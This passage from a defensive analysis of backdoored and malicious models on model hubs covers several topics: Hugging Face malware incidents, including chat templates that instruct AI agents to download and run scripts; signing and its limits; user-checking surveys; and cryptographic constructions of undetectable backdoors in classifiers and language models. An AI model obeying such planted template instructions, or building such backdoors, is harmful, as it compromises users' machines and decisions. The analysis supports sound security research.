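The incident reports from 2025 and 2026 are also about harmful code or altered templates. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) covers the two models that ReversingLabs reported. Their code payloads gave an outsider remote control of the user's machine and apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months. Neither model imitated a well-known one, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new technique.

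In March 2026, somebody uploaded a supposed copy of the language model Qwen2 to Hugging Face. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it contained no real weights, only a code payload of about 10 kilobytes. When it was discovered, Hugging Face's scanners had either found no problem or not yet finished. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes a code payload in files named like adapter weights. Hugging Face had flagged that repository as unsafe, but it was still open to the public when Ali reported it in May.

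The same month, an account called "Open-OSS" published a more elaborate impersonation, a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which is a model that finds and removes personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, so this payload was also code. HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six repositories under another account, several of them named after well-known models.

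The reports from November 2026 are closer to the backdoors in the research literature. 黃's Hong Kong news report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, describes a scan of more than 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories that found five malicious ones, which belonged to two newly registered accounts. Two of the models had a malicious program appended to the model file after the weights. Their chat template made the model begin each answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would extract and start the program.

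The other three had no attached program. When the user's message contained certain words, their chat template added an instruction for an AI agent, a model that can operate the computer, to download and run a script. This backdoor was in the template rather than the weights, much like the one Fogel and colleagues demonstrated.

The two models with the attached program also changed after publication. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates the first upload to 14 November and the update that added the harmful template to 26 November. It says the program was in the files from the start, with nothing to run it, but 黃 says the early files were clean. Either way, a user who downloaded a model in the first few days and took no updates would not have received the harmful template.

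None of these incidents involved a backdoor in the weights. One likely reason is that a criminal can use stolen passwords immediately, while a backdoored classifier is useful only to someone who can exploit its wrong answers. Another is that code payloads are much easier to find than backdoors in the weights. A successful backdoor might never be reported, so these cases don't show that nobody has planted one.

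### How little an account costs

Some criminals use Hugging Face without supplying a working model, and their campaigns show how easy accounts are to get. JFrog found 175 accounts with 3,501 pages that led visitors to malware disguised as tools for the game Roblox. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that most of the accounts were created the previous year, but all the pages appeared on one day. An account's age is therefore weak evidence that its owner is honest. The attackers seemed to expect Hugging Face to delete the pages within days, and prepared the next batch in advance.

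In another campaign, criminals stored Android malware on the hub. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* reports that after a takedown they opened a new repository with different icons and the same malicious code. In terms of the inequality, the hub had made discovery very likely, but the attackers still lost very little.

### What anonymity costs the provider

An unknown provider has to attract users without an established reputation. The makers of the fake Privacy Filter seem to have done this by faking popularity. Their repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two formats that look automatically generated. The fake Qwen2 model got only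 108 downloads in three days, and the five repositories from November got 2,807 in total before Hugging Face removed them. Even these smaller figures overstate the number of victims, because not everyone who downloads a model runs its harmful part.

The provider may also never find out who uses the model. Publishers on Hugging Face can ask for contact details before allowing a download, as shown by the access notice for *modelaudit-gguf-ssti-poc*, a security researcher's demonstration. A malicious provider could collect names this way, but the request might deter some users, and the person who downloads a model may not be the one who runs it.

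A provider could also search the internet for its own model. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying publicly reachable computers that ran open language models, and found thousands. In about a quarter of cases they could read the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). A provider might learn the model's purpose from such a prompt. But it would not find the clinic's server, which accepts no traffic from outside.

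The provider of the X-ray model knows roughly what its users do, because few people download a chest X-ray classifier for anything but reading chest X-rays. The provider does not know which clinics have installed the model, what their patients and scanners are like, or whether anyone has retrained it, and nobody tells the provider if the backdoor works.

We can include this uncertainty in the inequality by multiplying the gain by s, the chance that a suitable victim adopts the model and the attack succeeds:

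s × G > p × L.

For the firm under contract, s might be close to 1, because it already has a customer. If s is 0.5% for the disposable account, the expected gain from the $200,000 attack is only $1,000, less than the expected loss of $2,000, so the attack no longer pays. If s is 2%, the expected gain is $4,000 and the attack pays again. The provider can also publish many models under many accounts, which raises the chance of finding a victim but also gives investigators more evidence.

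Anonymous publishing is better suited to attacks that work on almost anyone than to attacks that depend on a particular user. An attacker who wanted to harm one clinic could recommend the model to its staff directly. That would remove much of the uncertainty about who had installed it, but the recommendation might help someone trace the attacker.

### What a signature proves

Signing is often proposed as a way to secure the supply of models. The publisher computes a hash of the model and signs it with a private key. The user recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Sigstore, the signing system that Gan and Ghodsi build on, ties each signature to an identity that the publisher proves by logging in, and keeps a log of signatures.

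These checks are slow for large models. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing a language model with 1.6 billion weights takes up to 26 seconds. Their system, Sentry, hashes the model on the graphics processor as it loads, up to 269 times faster than the ordinary method they compared it with. The user can then check the model every time it loads and catch an insider who changes the file after installation. Sentry can also compute a separate digest for each layer, so the user can see whether fine-tuning changed only the intended layers.

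A valid signature proves that someone with control of the signing identity approved this exact file. Sentry is meant to catch tampering in transit to or from the hub, at the hub, or on the user's disk. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the signing provider is secure. Like a plain hash, a signature does not help against a malicious provider, who can sign a backdoored model.

Signing deters providers more effectively when they have something to lose. A named firm would find it hard to claim that somebody else had altered a model it had signed. Signing also protects a pseudonymous publisher with a good record, since a thief with a stolen hub token could not sign as that publisher without also getting into the separate signing account. Signing adds very little for a disposable account, because the signing identity can be just as new and easy to abandon.

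A signature could have exposed the fake Privacy Filter if OpenAI had signed the original and users had known to look for OpenAI's identity. It would not have stopped the two models whose templates changed in November, because their publisher could have signed both the original files and the harmful update. Similarly, the clinic could use a signature to confirm that its copy of the X-ray model is exactly what the account published, but it would still not know who owns the account or whether that person is honest.

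## What do non-expert users check, and what do the checks prove?

A clinic that cannot find out who published its X-ray model can still examine the model. The threat model so far assumes that the clinic only measures accuracy on a few hundred of its own images. Other threat models assume that users do more, and some real users do less. What users check affects which attacks count as successful, since an attack that would fail against a careful user may work against a careless one.

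### What threat models assume about the user

BadNets makes the simplest assumption, that the user only checks whether the model's accuracy on a held-out test set reaches a threshold, a*. A higher threshold is harder for the attacker to meet.

When Gu and colleagues amplified their backdoor, it caused more errors on signs with the trigger but also more errors on clean signs. With an amplification factor of 10, the network retrained for Swedish traffic signs correctly classified 71.3% of clean signs and 49.7% of signs with the trigger. With a factor of 100, it correctly classified 59.4% and 30.8%. A user who required 70% accuracy on clean signs would accept the weaker backdoor and reject the stronger one, while a user who required only 55% would accept both.

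A non-expert such as the clinic may struggle to choose a* well because it has no model of its own for comparison and no contract that specifies a value.

*NTD* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) also assumes a user with little machine-learning expertise or computing power, who therefore cannot use most published defences. Some defences search for the trigger for days, and others may need thousands of extra models for comparison. The user does have a small set of clean, labelled examples and a second model, which they downloaded from a public site before commissioning the suspect one. The attacker does not know which model the user downloaded.

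The defence runs while the suspect model is in use. When the suspect model assigns an image to a class, the software picks a few clean examples of that class, uses the second model to measure how much the new image resembles them, and rejects the image if the resemblance is too weak. Suppose a backdoored face-recognition model identifies a stranger in a particular pair of sunglasses as the administrator. The second model does not contain the backdoor, so the sunglasses should not make it score the stranger as similar to the administrator.

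In tests on faces, the defence missed 2% of images with the trigger and wrongly rejected 1% of clean ones. On traffic signs both rates were 5%, and on animals they were 5% and 6%. An attack on this user succeeds only if the second model also matches the image with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. A sticker that makes the first model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign should usually fail.

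The clinic would probably get worse results because urgent and routine chest X-rays look much alike. The difference may be one small shadow, so a general measure of resemblance might not separate them. Li and colleagues recommend a second model trained for a similar task, which may be hard to find. Somebody also has to choose that model, install the software and set the threshold for rejection, although Li and colleagues say their method needs no expertise because the user does not train anything.

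*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) assumes a much better-equipped user. This user lacks computing power, expertise or both, yet may examine the model with current backdoor detectors, retrain it to remove backdoors, and screen inputs for triggers. This combination is slightly strange, because running a research group's detector usually takes some of the expertise the user is supposed to lack.

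To get past this user, Ma and colleagues make the backdoor also require an ordinary feature unrelated to the task, such as a smile in face recognition or rain in a picture of a traffic sign. The attacker adds the trigger to some smiling faces and mislabels them, then adds the same trigger to some unsmiling faces and keeps their correct labels. The network learns to respond only to the trigger and a smile together. Many detectors assume that a trigger works on every image of a class, which is false for this backdoor.

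When the attacker controlled the training and used smiles as the second condition, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time. Clean accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 97.6% for a network without the backdoor. The trigger alone activated the backdoor in 0.4% of cases, and a smile alone in 1.8%. Ma and colleagues tested eleven defences and report that none was robust against the attack.

A user who only measures accuracy would not notice even the much simpler backdoors of 2017, so a provider targeting such users does not need the second condition. For the same reason, a paper in which a detector catches a simple attack offers a clinic little reassurance unless the clinic will run the detector.

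### What users say they check

Liu and colleagues' survey, published in 2022, gives some idea of which assumption is realistic. They collected 400 responses over five months from four groups:

- **Machine-learning researchers (199):** authors of papers at leading conferences on machine learning, artificial intelligence and computer vision.
- **Practitioners (91):** contributors to projects in these fields on the code-sharing site GitHub who did not describe themselves as academics or students, and industrial members of a university–industry research centre.
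- **Students (75):** members of four classes at three research universities.
- **Security researchers (35):** authors of papers at major security conferences.

The survey asked what respondents "usually" do with a model from the internet or a third party, and let them choose several answers. The percentages below leave out the 24 people who had never used such a model.

| Usual practice | ML researchers | Practitioners | Students | Security researchers |
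|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number who had used such models | 186 | 87 | 72 | 31 |
| Adopt without verification | 22.0% | 27.6% | 45.8% | 35.5% |
| Measure accuracy on a dataset | 73.7% | 62.1% | 51.4% | 67.7% |
| Read the code | 44.6% | 21.8% | 19.4% | 54.8% |
| Run a scanning tool | 9.1% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Fine-tune on their own data | 66.1% | 51.7% | 34.7% | 35.5% |

The BadNets assumption fits these answers best. More than half of every group measured accuracy, but fewer than a tenth of any group ran a scanning tool, so the user Ma and colleagues imagine is rare even among specialists. Only 44.6% of the researchers and 21.8% of the practitioners said they read the code, and 22.0% of the researchers and 27.6% of the practitioners adopted models without any validation.

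The true figures could well be worse, because people may overstate how careful they are, and those who care about security may be more likely to answer. Respondents said whether they examine code, but not what they look for, and many people read code only to find out how to run it. The question about accuracy gave a "benchmark" dataset as an example. The provider can also get public benchmarks, so testing on one is a weaker check than testing on the clinic's private X-rays. Liu and colleagues give margins of error of 7 percentage points for the researchers and 10 for the practitioners, but these cover only chance variation in who answered.

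Everyone surveyed had published research, contributed to software or taken a relevant class, so none of the four groups represents the non-expert users in the threat models. The students were probably the least experienced, and nearly half of them adopted models without verifying them. This suggests that people with no training check even less, although a clinic might have purchasing rules or an outside consultant that a student lacks.

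### Users' sense of security

Users also rely on settings and labels that indicate a model is safe. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, studied whether these users are as protected as they believe. They recruited people through social media and by contacting machine-learning professionals directly, and did not tell participants that the study was about security. Of the 62 people who finished the survey, the analysis covers only the 53 who had loaded or shared models.

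The 53 participants saw short scripts that load a shared model and rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10. Two scripts used Keras, a popular package for building neural networks, and differed only in whether its "safe mode" was on. Turning it on raised average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8 and reduced the number of participants worried that the file might run harmful code from 44 to 8. A similar pair used PyTorch, another popular package, with and without an option that loads only the weights. With the option, average comfort rose from 5.9 to 7.0, and the number worried about harmful code fell from 28 to 13. Thirty-nine participants said they would be more comfortable if the model came from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans uploads.

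This confidence is partly justified, because the settings block some kinds of code. However, Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, a tool for sharing models that Hugging Face introduced. Each one allowed a model file to run arbitrary code on the user's machine. The Skops developers have since fixed the three Skops vulnerabilities.

With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues then uploaded files that exploited these vulnerabilities. The hub labelled two working exploits "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the file format. It also labelled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a component that can carry code. So a user who saw a "Safe" label could not tell whether the scanners had checked the file and found nothing or had been unable to check it.

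This study is small, and Digregorio and colleagues call its results indicative rather than representative. Its participants were no closer to non-experts than Liu and colleagues' were, since 33 of the 53 worked mainly in machine learning or AI and nine in cybersecurity. Four of the eight people who still worried about Keras in safe mode were security specialists. People without a security background may be more easily reassured, but eight people are too few to be sure.

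Even a perfect safe mode would protect only against code payloads. A backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, so loading only the weights would still load the backdoor.

### What users do

More recent evidence comes from published software, so it does not rely on self-reports. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for unsafe file formats, architectural backdoors or unsafe run-time operations. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in the code of at least one public project. More than 5,000 GitHub repositories referred to a flagged model. One flagged sentiment classifier, with over 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 repositories.

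Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in how 1,156 program files used flagged models. None of the patterns included a step to verify where the model came from or to remove anything dangerous from it. Developers often relied on the loading software's default settings, and some switched protections off.

This is good evidence that automatic checks are rare in public code, but it does not show that nobody checks. A developer who examined a model by hand would leave no trace in the code, and a search for recurring patterns could miss an unusual check. A flag is weak evidence that a model is harmful, because the database belongs to the security firm Protect AI, whose scanner marked harmless Keras models as suspicious in tests by Digregorio and colleagues.

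In 2017, Gu and colleagues found a model on a popular sharing site whose published hash did not match the file people were downloading. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The researchers think the publisher had probably just forgotten to update the hash, but users had no way of knowing that. Another 22 models linked from the site had no hash.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) examined safetensors, a file format for model weights that is designed not to run code when loaded. It found that most models on Hugging Face still used unsafe formats, and that developers were not accepting the conversions offered by Hugging Face's automatic tool. It advises users to confirm that a model's authors are known and trusted and to load the model in a secure environment, but the clinic can do only the second.

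All these studies cover people who write software or work with models. They support the assumption that users check little, but they do not measure what a clinic, law firm or small factory does with a model it has downloaded.

### What an accuracy test proves

Suppose the clinic picks n test images at random from its normal work, and that a fraction q of such images contain the trigger by chance. Each image has a probability of 1 − q of not containing it, so the probability that the test misses the trigger altogether is

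(1 − q)^n ≈ e^(−nq).

If one in a million images contains the trigger, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 99% chance of containing none with the trigger. For a set of 300, the chance is 99.97%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one image with the trigger, the clinic would need about three million images, which would take more than 160 years to collect at 50 X-rays a day.

The clinic's real chance of discovering the backdoor is lower still. A model without a backdoor and with 95% accuracy makes about 500 mistakes on 10,000 images, and a single mistake caused by a trigger would look like any other. The provider can also choose a trigger that never occurs naturally, like the bright corner pixel in Gu and colleagues' digit experiments. Then q is zero, and no number of ordinary images will reveal the backdoor. Requiring a second, unrelated feature to activate the backdoor also makes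 accidental discovery less likely. If a mark appears in one image in 10,000 and the second feature in one in ten, the two appear together in only one in 100,000.

The test does tell the clinic something about ordinary images. Suppose the model gets all n test images right. If its true error rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

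because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the "rule of three": after n random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. For 300 images, the bound is 1%, and for 10,000 it is 0.03%.

A real classifier will make some mistakes, which raises the upper bound on its error rate. If the model gets 15 of 300 images wrong, the observed error rate is 5% and the upper bound is about 7.6%. The clinic should also check urgent cases separately, because missing one is more dangerous. If only 30 of the 300 images are urgent and the model recognises all of them, it could still miss up to 10% of urgent cases, by the rule of three.

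All these bounds apply to average error over the images in the clinic's normal work. An attacker is interested in a different set of images. Let e₀ be the model's error rate on images without the trigger and e₁ its error rate on images with it. The average error rate is then

R = (1 − q)e₀ + q·e₁.

If q is one in a million, a backdoor that raises e₁ from 0 to 1 raises R by only one in a million. Because q·e₁ cannot be larger than R, e₁ is at most R/q. After 10,000 tests without a failure, R is at most 0.0003, so the bound on e₁ is 0.0003/0.000001 = 300, which is useless because an error rate cannot be more than 1. To limit e₁, the clinic would have to test more than 3/q images, the same three million as before.

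An attacker who can put the trigger into an image does not have to wait for it to appear by chance. The relevant error rate for that image is e₁, and the clinic learned nothing about e₁ from the accuracy test.

If nobody can tamper with the clinic's images, and future images come from the same source as the test images and are similar to them, average error is the right thing to measure. A backdoor triggered only by a one-in-a-million coincidence would then do very little harm compared with the model's ordinary mistakes. But the accuracy test loses most of its value against a backdoor if the provider can influence the images.

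Past images can also differ from future ones even if nobody tampers with them. The clinic might buy a new scanner or start seeing different patients, or the backdoor might depend on a future date. The test images may also be atypical, because the clinic uses X-rays with known diagnoses, and doctors are more likely to have followed up the serious ones.

Measuring accuracy also doesn't show whether a model contains harmful code. Such code can run as soon as the model loads, so the clinic could infect its server by running the test.

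### The provider's own scores

Providers often publish benchmark scores with their models. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a dishonest provider can make up the results. This is a serious problem with hosted models whose weights are private. Anyone who has downloaded a model can repeat the test on the same public data, though a non-expert might need help.

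A genuine score gives the clinic little extra protection, because it is another average over ordinary images, which the provider knows and may have trained the model on. A backdoored model can get a high score without the provider faking it. The score might also influence the clinic's choice of a*. If the backdoor has lowered the model's accuracy by a few points, the provider could advertise a slightly lower score than a model without a backdoor would get, so that the clinic is not disappointed by its own result.

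South and colleagues propose a way to prove that a published score is genuine. They use a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, which others can check without seeing the secret parts, in this case the model's weights. The provider translates the model into arithmetic constraints, runs it on each test example, and produces a proof for each answer that weights with a particular hash gave it. Anyone can check the proofs and compare the answers with the correct labels. The provider can later prove in the same way that an answer given to a customer came from the model it had tested.

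Proofs take much longer to make than to check. For an image network with about 20,000 weights, each proof took 3.1 seconds to make and 0.03 seconds to check. For an image generator with about a million weights, each took 142 seconds to make. At that rate, proofs for 10,000 test examples would take more than 16 days on one machine. For a language model with only 250,000 weights, making a proof for each piece of text it produced took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file. South and colleagues acknowledge that the time and storage required rule out the largest current models.

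Such a proof would show whether a fixed set of weights achieved the stated score on a stated dataset. It would be most useful to customers of a hosted service, who cannot see the weights and might receive a cheaper model than the one advertised. The clinic already has the weights, so the proof would mainly save it from repeating the benchmark.

The proof would not show whether the benchmark resembles the clinic's patients, whether the provider trained on the test data, or whether the model contains a backdoor. Gu and colleagues' backdoored digit network could have received a valid proof of its accuracy on clean images. South and colleagues write that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A malicious provider will not include the trigger in the evaluation.

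How much users can check also depends on the form of the proof. The provider can publish a separate proof for every test example, so users can see each answer and calculate the accuracy for each class. It can also combine them into one proof that reveals only the overall score, which protects its outputs from being copied. A user who received the combined proof for Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network with the bomb trigger would not have seen that its accuracy had dropped mainly on speed-limit signs.

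## Would an expert find what a non-expert misses?

The clinic could hire an expert to run detection tools on its X-ray model, read the architecture and analyse the weights, which nobody on its staff can do. This would help against many ordinary backdoors. However, since 2022 cryptographers have proved that there are backdoors no expert could detect with a realistic amount of computing time. How much this matters to the clinic depends on which models the proofs cover.

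### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first precise definition. They start from an honest training algorithm, Train, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. A backdoor then consists of two algorithms:

- **Backdoor** takes the same examples and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key.
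- **Activate** takes any input x and the key, and returns a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

We can think of detection as a game in which a referee flips a coin to give a tester either an honest classifier or a backdoored one, and the tester guesses which it is. If the guess is right with probability p, the tester's advantage is |2p − 1|. The advantage is 0 for random guessing, 0.1 for a tester who is right 55% of the time, and 1 for a tester who is always right.

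A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient tester shrinks towards zero as the model or the key gets larger. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Trying every possible key takes too long to count as efficient.

The game has a black-box version and a white-box version, depending on the tester's access to the classifier. The clinic has the weights, so its expert would play the white-box version, which is much harder for the provider to win.

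An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy, since a tester could measure the difference. The inputs that trigger it must therefore almost never occur in ordinary data, so an accuracy test on the clinic's own images will miss them.

### The bank and the signature

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier uses the customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and the bank checks its accuracy on held-out data. Snoogle then secretly sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells customers how to change a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank approves the loan.

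One way to build this backdoor uses a digital signature and works for any classifier. As with signed models, only the holder of the secret key, here Snoogle, can produce a valid signature. Seeing many signed messages does not help anyone else sign a new one.

Snoogle treats the main content of each application as a message m and the unimportant digits as a possible signature z. It adds a signature check to the classifier. If z is a valid signature of m, the check overrides the original classifier's decision. Otherwise, that decision stands. To clean a profile, Snoogle signs m and replaces z with the signature.

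The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography requires at least this assumption. A black-box tester would have to forge a digital signature to find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree. A customer who buys one profile altered to trigger the backdoor cannot use it to work out how to alter another, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

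An expert who reads the weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor, because the construction does not try to hide the component that checks signatures. The expert could not activate the backdoor, but finding an unexplained signature checker would be reason enough to reject the model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, so the component need not make a large network deeper. They suggest that a provider might be able to disguise it, but do not prove this.

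The input must also have room for the signature. Common schemes produce signatures of several hundred bits, which is more than the last digits of a loan amount can hold. An X-ray with a million pixels has plenty of room, since changing the lowest bit of a pixel makes no visible difference.

Retraining may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a provider can convert any neural network into one that gives exactly the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of training. The new network is of similar size, with one more layer, and is redundant enough that changing any single weight has no effect on the output, so gradient descent has no direction in which to improve it. This is an exception to Hong and colleagues' view that enough retraining always removes a backdoor. But a user who tried to adapt such a model to new data would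 find that it learned nothing, which should look suspicious.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that survives white-box inspection, but for a much narrower class of models. It uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of the network consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the second. The classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ),

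where the training algorithm chooses the weights wᵢ, and the gᵢ and bᵢ are random.

A malicious provider follows this procedure on the right data, except that it draws the gᵢ and bᵢ from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret key. Adding the key to an input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about π. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

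A tester would have to tell the provider's random numbers from honestly generated ones to detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar backdoor for another simple kind of network relies on the difficulty of a different problem, sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA).

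The bank could demand proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and Snoogle could honestly provide it. But the bank would also have to control the random numbers, for example by supplying them itself. The clinic took no part in the training, so it can demand neither.

This backdoor has two weaknesses that the signature version lacks. The altered input is x plus the key, so a customer can recover the key by subtracting the original profile from the cleaned one, then set up a rival service. The key may also be of little value, because an attacker without it can efficiently find even better ways to fool the same classifier, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

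Both white-box constructions cover networks with a single hidden layer. Modern networks have many layers, and training normally changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor is possible in such networks. Their statement that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" under standard assumptions is therefore too broad when applied to an expert reading the weights of an ordinary deep network.

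### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained in any way, provided honest providers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation turns a program into one that does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might obfuscate its models to protect its trade secrets or training data.

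The paper begins with a crude backdoor, in which the model checks the lowest bits of the input for a password. Anyone who reads the model can see the check and learn the password, and anyone who sees one altered input can copy it. The full construction uses cryptography to prevent both. The resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable, like the one for random features, and non-replicable, like the one based on signatures.

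The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues show how to obfuscate a neural network by converting it into a circuit of logical operations and back. For language models they also need a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, because text has no unimportant digits to change.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Known methods for indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use. The clinic's expert would also have to compare the backdoored model with honest models obfuscated in the same way. Few providers obfuscate their models like this today, and a small clinic could reasonably refuse any deliberately unreadable model.

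### A hidden direction in the weights

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap between theory and practice in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They built and tested a "Sparse Backdoor" that works on already trained image classifiers of standard types.

Such a classifier has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by one or more fully connected layers that turn the list into scores for the labels. The provider leaves the encoder alone and proceeds as follows:

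1. It picks a secret direction s₁ in the space of encoder outputs. The direction is sparse, meaning that only a few of its coordinates are not zero.
2. It searches for a faint pattern of pixels that moves the encoder's output along s₁ when added to any image. This pattern is the trigger.
3. It changes some of the weights in the next layer so that they respond to movement along s₁ and pass it on along another sparse direction, and so on through the layers.
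4. In the last layer, it gives the strongest response to the label it wants the model to choose.

In a layer with secret direction s, each changed column of weights becomes

w̃ = w + η + ξs,

where w is the original column, η is random noise in every coordinate, and ξ is a random number that sets the strength of the backdoor. The noise is there to hide ξs. Without the backdoor, the column would be w + η.

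Telling the two apart amounts to solving the sparse PCA problem. The tester sees a cloud of random points and has to decide whether it is round or slightly stretched along one unknown sparse direction. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do this when the stretch is small enough. The evidence comes from the planted clique problem, where the task is to detect whether a group of mutually connected points has been hidden in a random network.

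Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures on small photographs of objects, house numbers and traffic signs, with ten runs for each of the nine combinations. The trigger changed no pixel by more than 24 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. On photographs of objects, it produced the chosen label in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases on average. Average success was lower on traffic signs, at 60.8% to 75.0%, and the rate varied greatly between runs.

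The loss of accuracy depended on the architecture. Vision transformers, a recent type of image network, lost at most 1.4 percentage points. A network called ResNet-18 fell from 94.3% to 85.2% on house numbers. A user who knew how accurate an honestly trained ResNet-18 should be would notice a nine-point drop, but the clinic has no such figure for its own model.

Fine-tuning gave mixed results. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images. In ResNet-18, the backdoor's success rate on house numbers fell from 80.4% to 3.1%, but in the other two architectures its success rate on photographs of objects stayed above 99%. Clean accuracy recovered quickly, often after one pass, whether or not the backdoor survived. A user might easily take this recovery as a sign that the model was safe.

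The proof shows that a tester cannot tell the backdoored model from a harmless copy with the same kind of noise. It does not show that a tester cannot tell it from an ordinary model without noise, and this gap matters to a cautious buyer. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector has to accept the noisy copy because it gives practically the same answers as the original. In their tests, the two agreed on between 97.2% and nearly 100% of images. But the clinic does not need to be fair. If its expert noticed the noise, the clinic could reject any model that had it and would lose little, since honest publishers have no obvious reason to add noise to a finished classifier.

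The guarantee also describes what happens as the layers grow wider. It gives no number for a layer of any particular size, so a clever test might still work on the networks people use.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot find

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability. Their honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing time would do little better than guess. The proof covers deep networks that satisfy three conditions:

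- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of random numbers, which training never changes, and produces a shorter list of numbers than it received.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so that inputs close together give outputs close together and distant inputs give distant outputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness of pixels.

The provider picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of A at random from the rows whose product with z is almost zero. Adding z to an input x barely changes the output, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax. Without z, finding any two different inputs with such similar outputs is as hard as solving the lattice problems.

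This backdoor gives the provider less control than the others do. The provider can make the model treat two different images as nearly the same, but cannot choose the model's answer. A possible target is a system that compares a new image with a stored one and raises an alarm if they differ.

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on small pictures of clothing. Their network turned each picture into a list of numbers that other programs could use to compare or classify pictures, and a simple classifier using these lists was about 89% accurate. They avoided training an ordinary ten-label classifier because reducing the output to ten numbers would break the condition about distances. The clinic's model, which reduces an X-ray to two labels, would also break it.

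The demonstration does not show that the backdoor was undetectable at that size. The theoretical bound on a tester's advantage is roughly √(m/n), where the first layer has n inputs and m outputs. With 784 inputs and 256 outputs, the bound is about 0.57, ignoring constants and logarithms, so it would allow a tester to be right most of the time. A real tester might do much worse than the bound allows, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure to future work.

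They also tried to find the secret in single layers with 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 outputs. The planted z brought the layer's output to within a billionth of zero, while the best of three other algorithms got no closer than 0.03. But the backdoor they planted was too strong for the statistical proof to apply. They conjecture that it may still be undetectable in practice.

| Backdoor | What the proof assumes | Models covered | Tester it defeats | Built and measured? |
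|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, Goldwasser and colleagues | One-way functions | Any classifier | Efficient, black-box | Proved only |
| Random features, Goldwasser and colleagues | Hard lattice problems, or sparse PCA for the second version | One hidden layer with a random first layer | Efficient, white-box | Proved only |
| Obfuscation, Kalavasis and colleagues | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation; also a steganographic function for language models | Models that honest providers would obfuscate | Efficient, white-box | Proved only |
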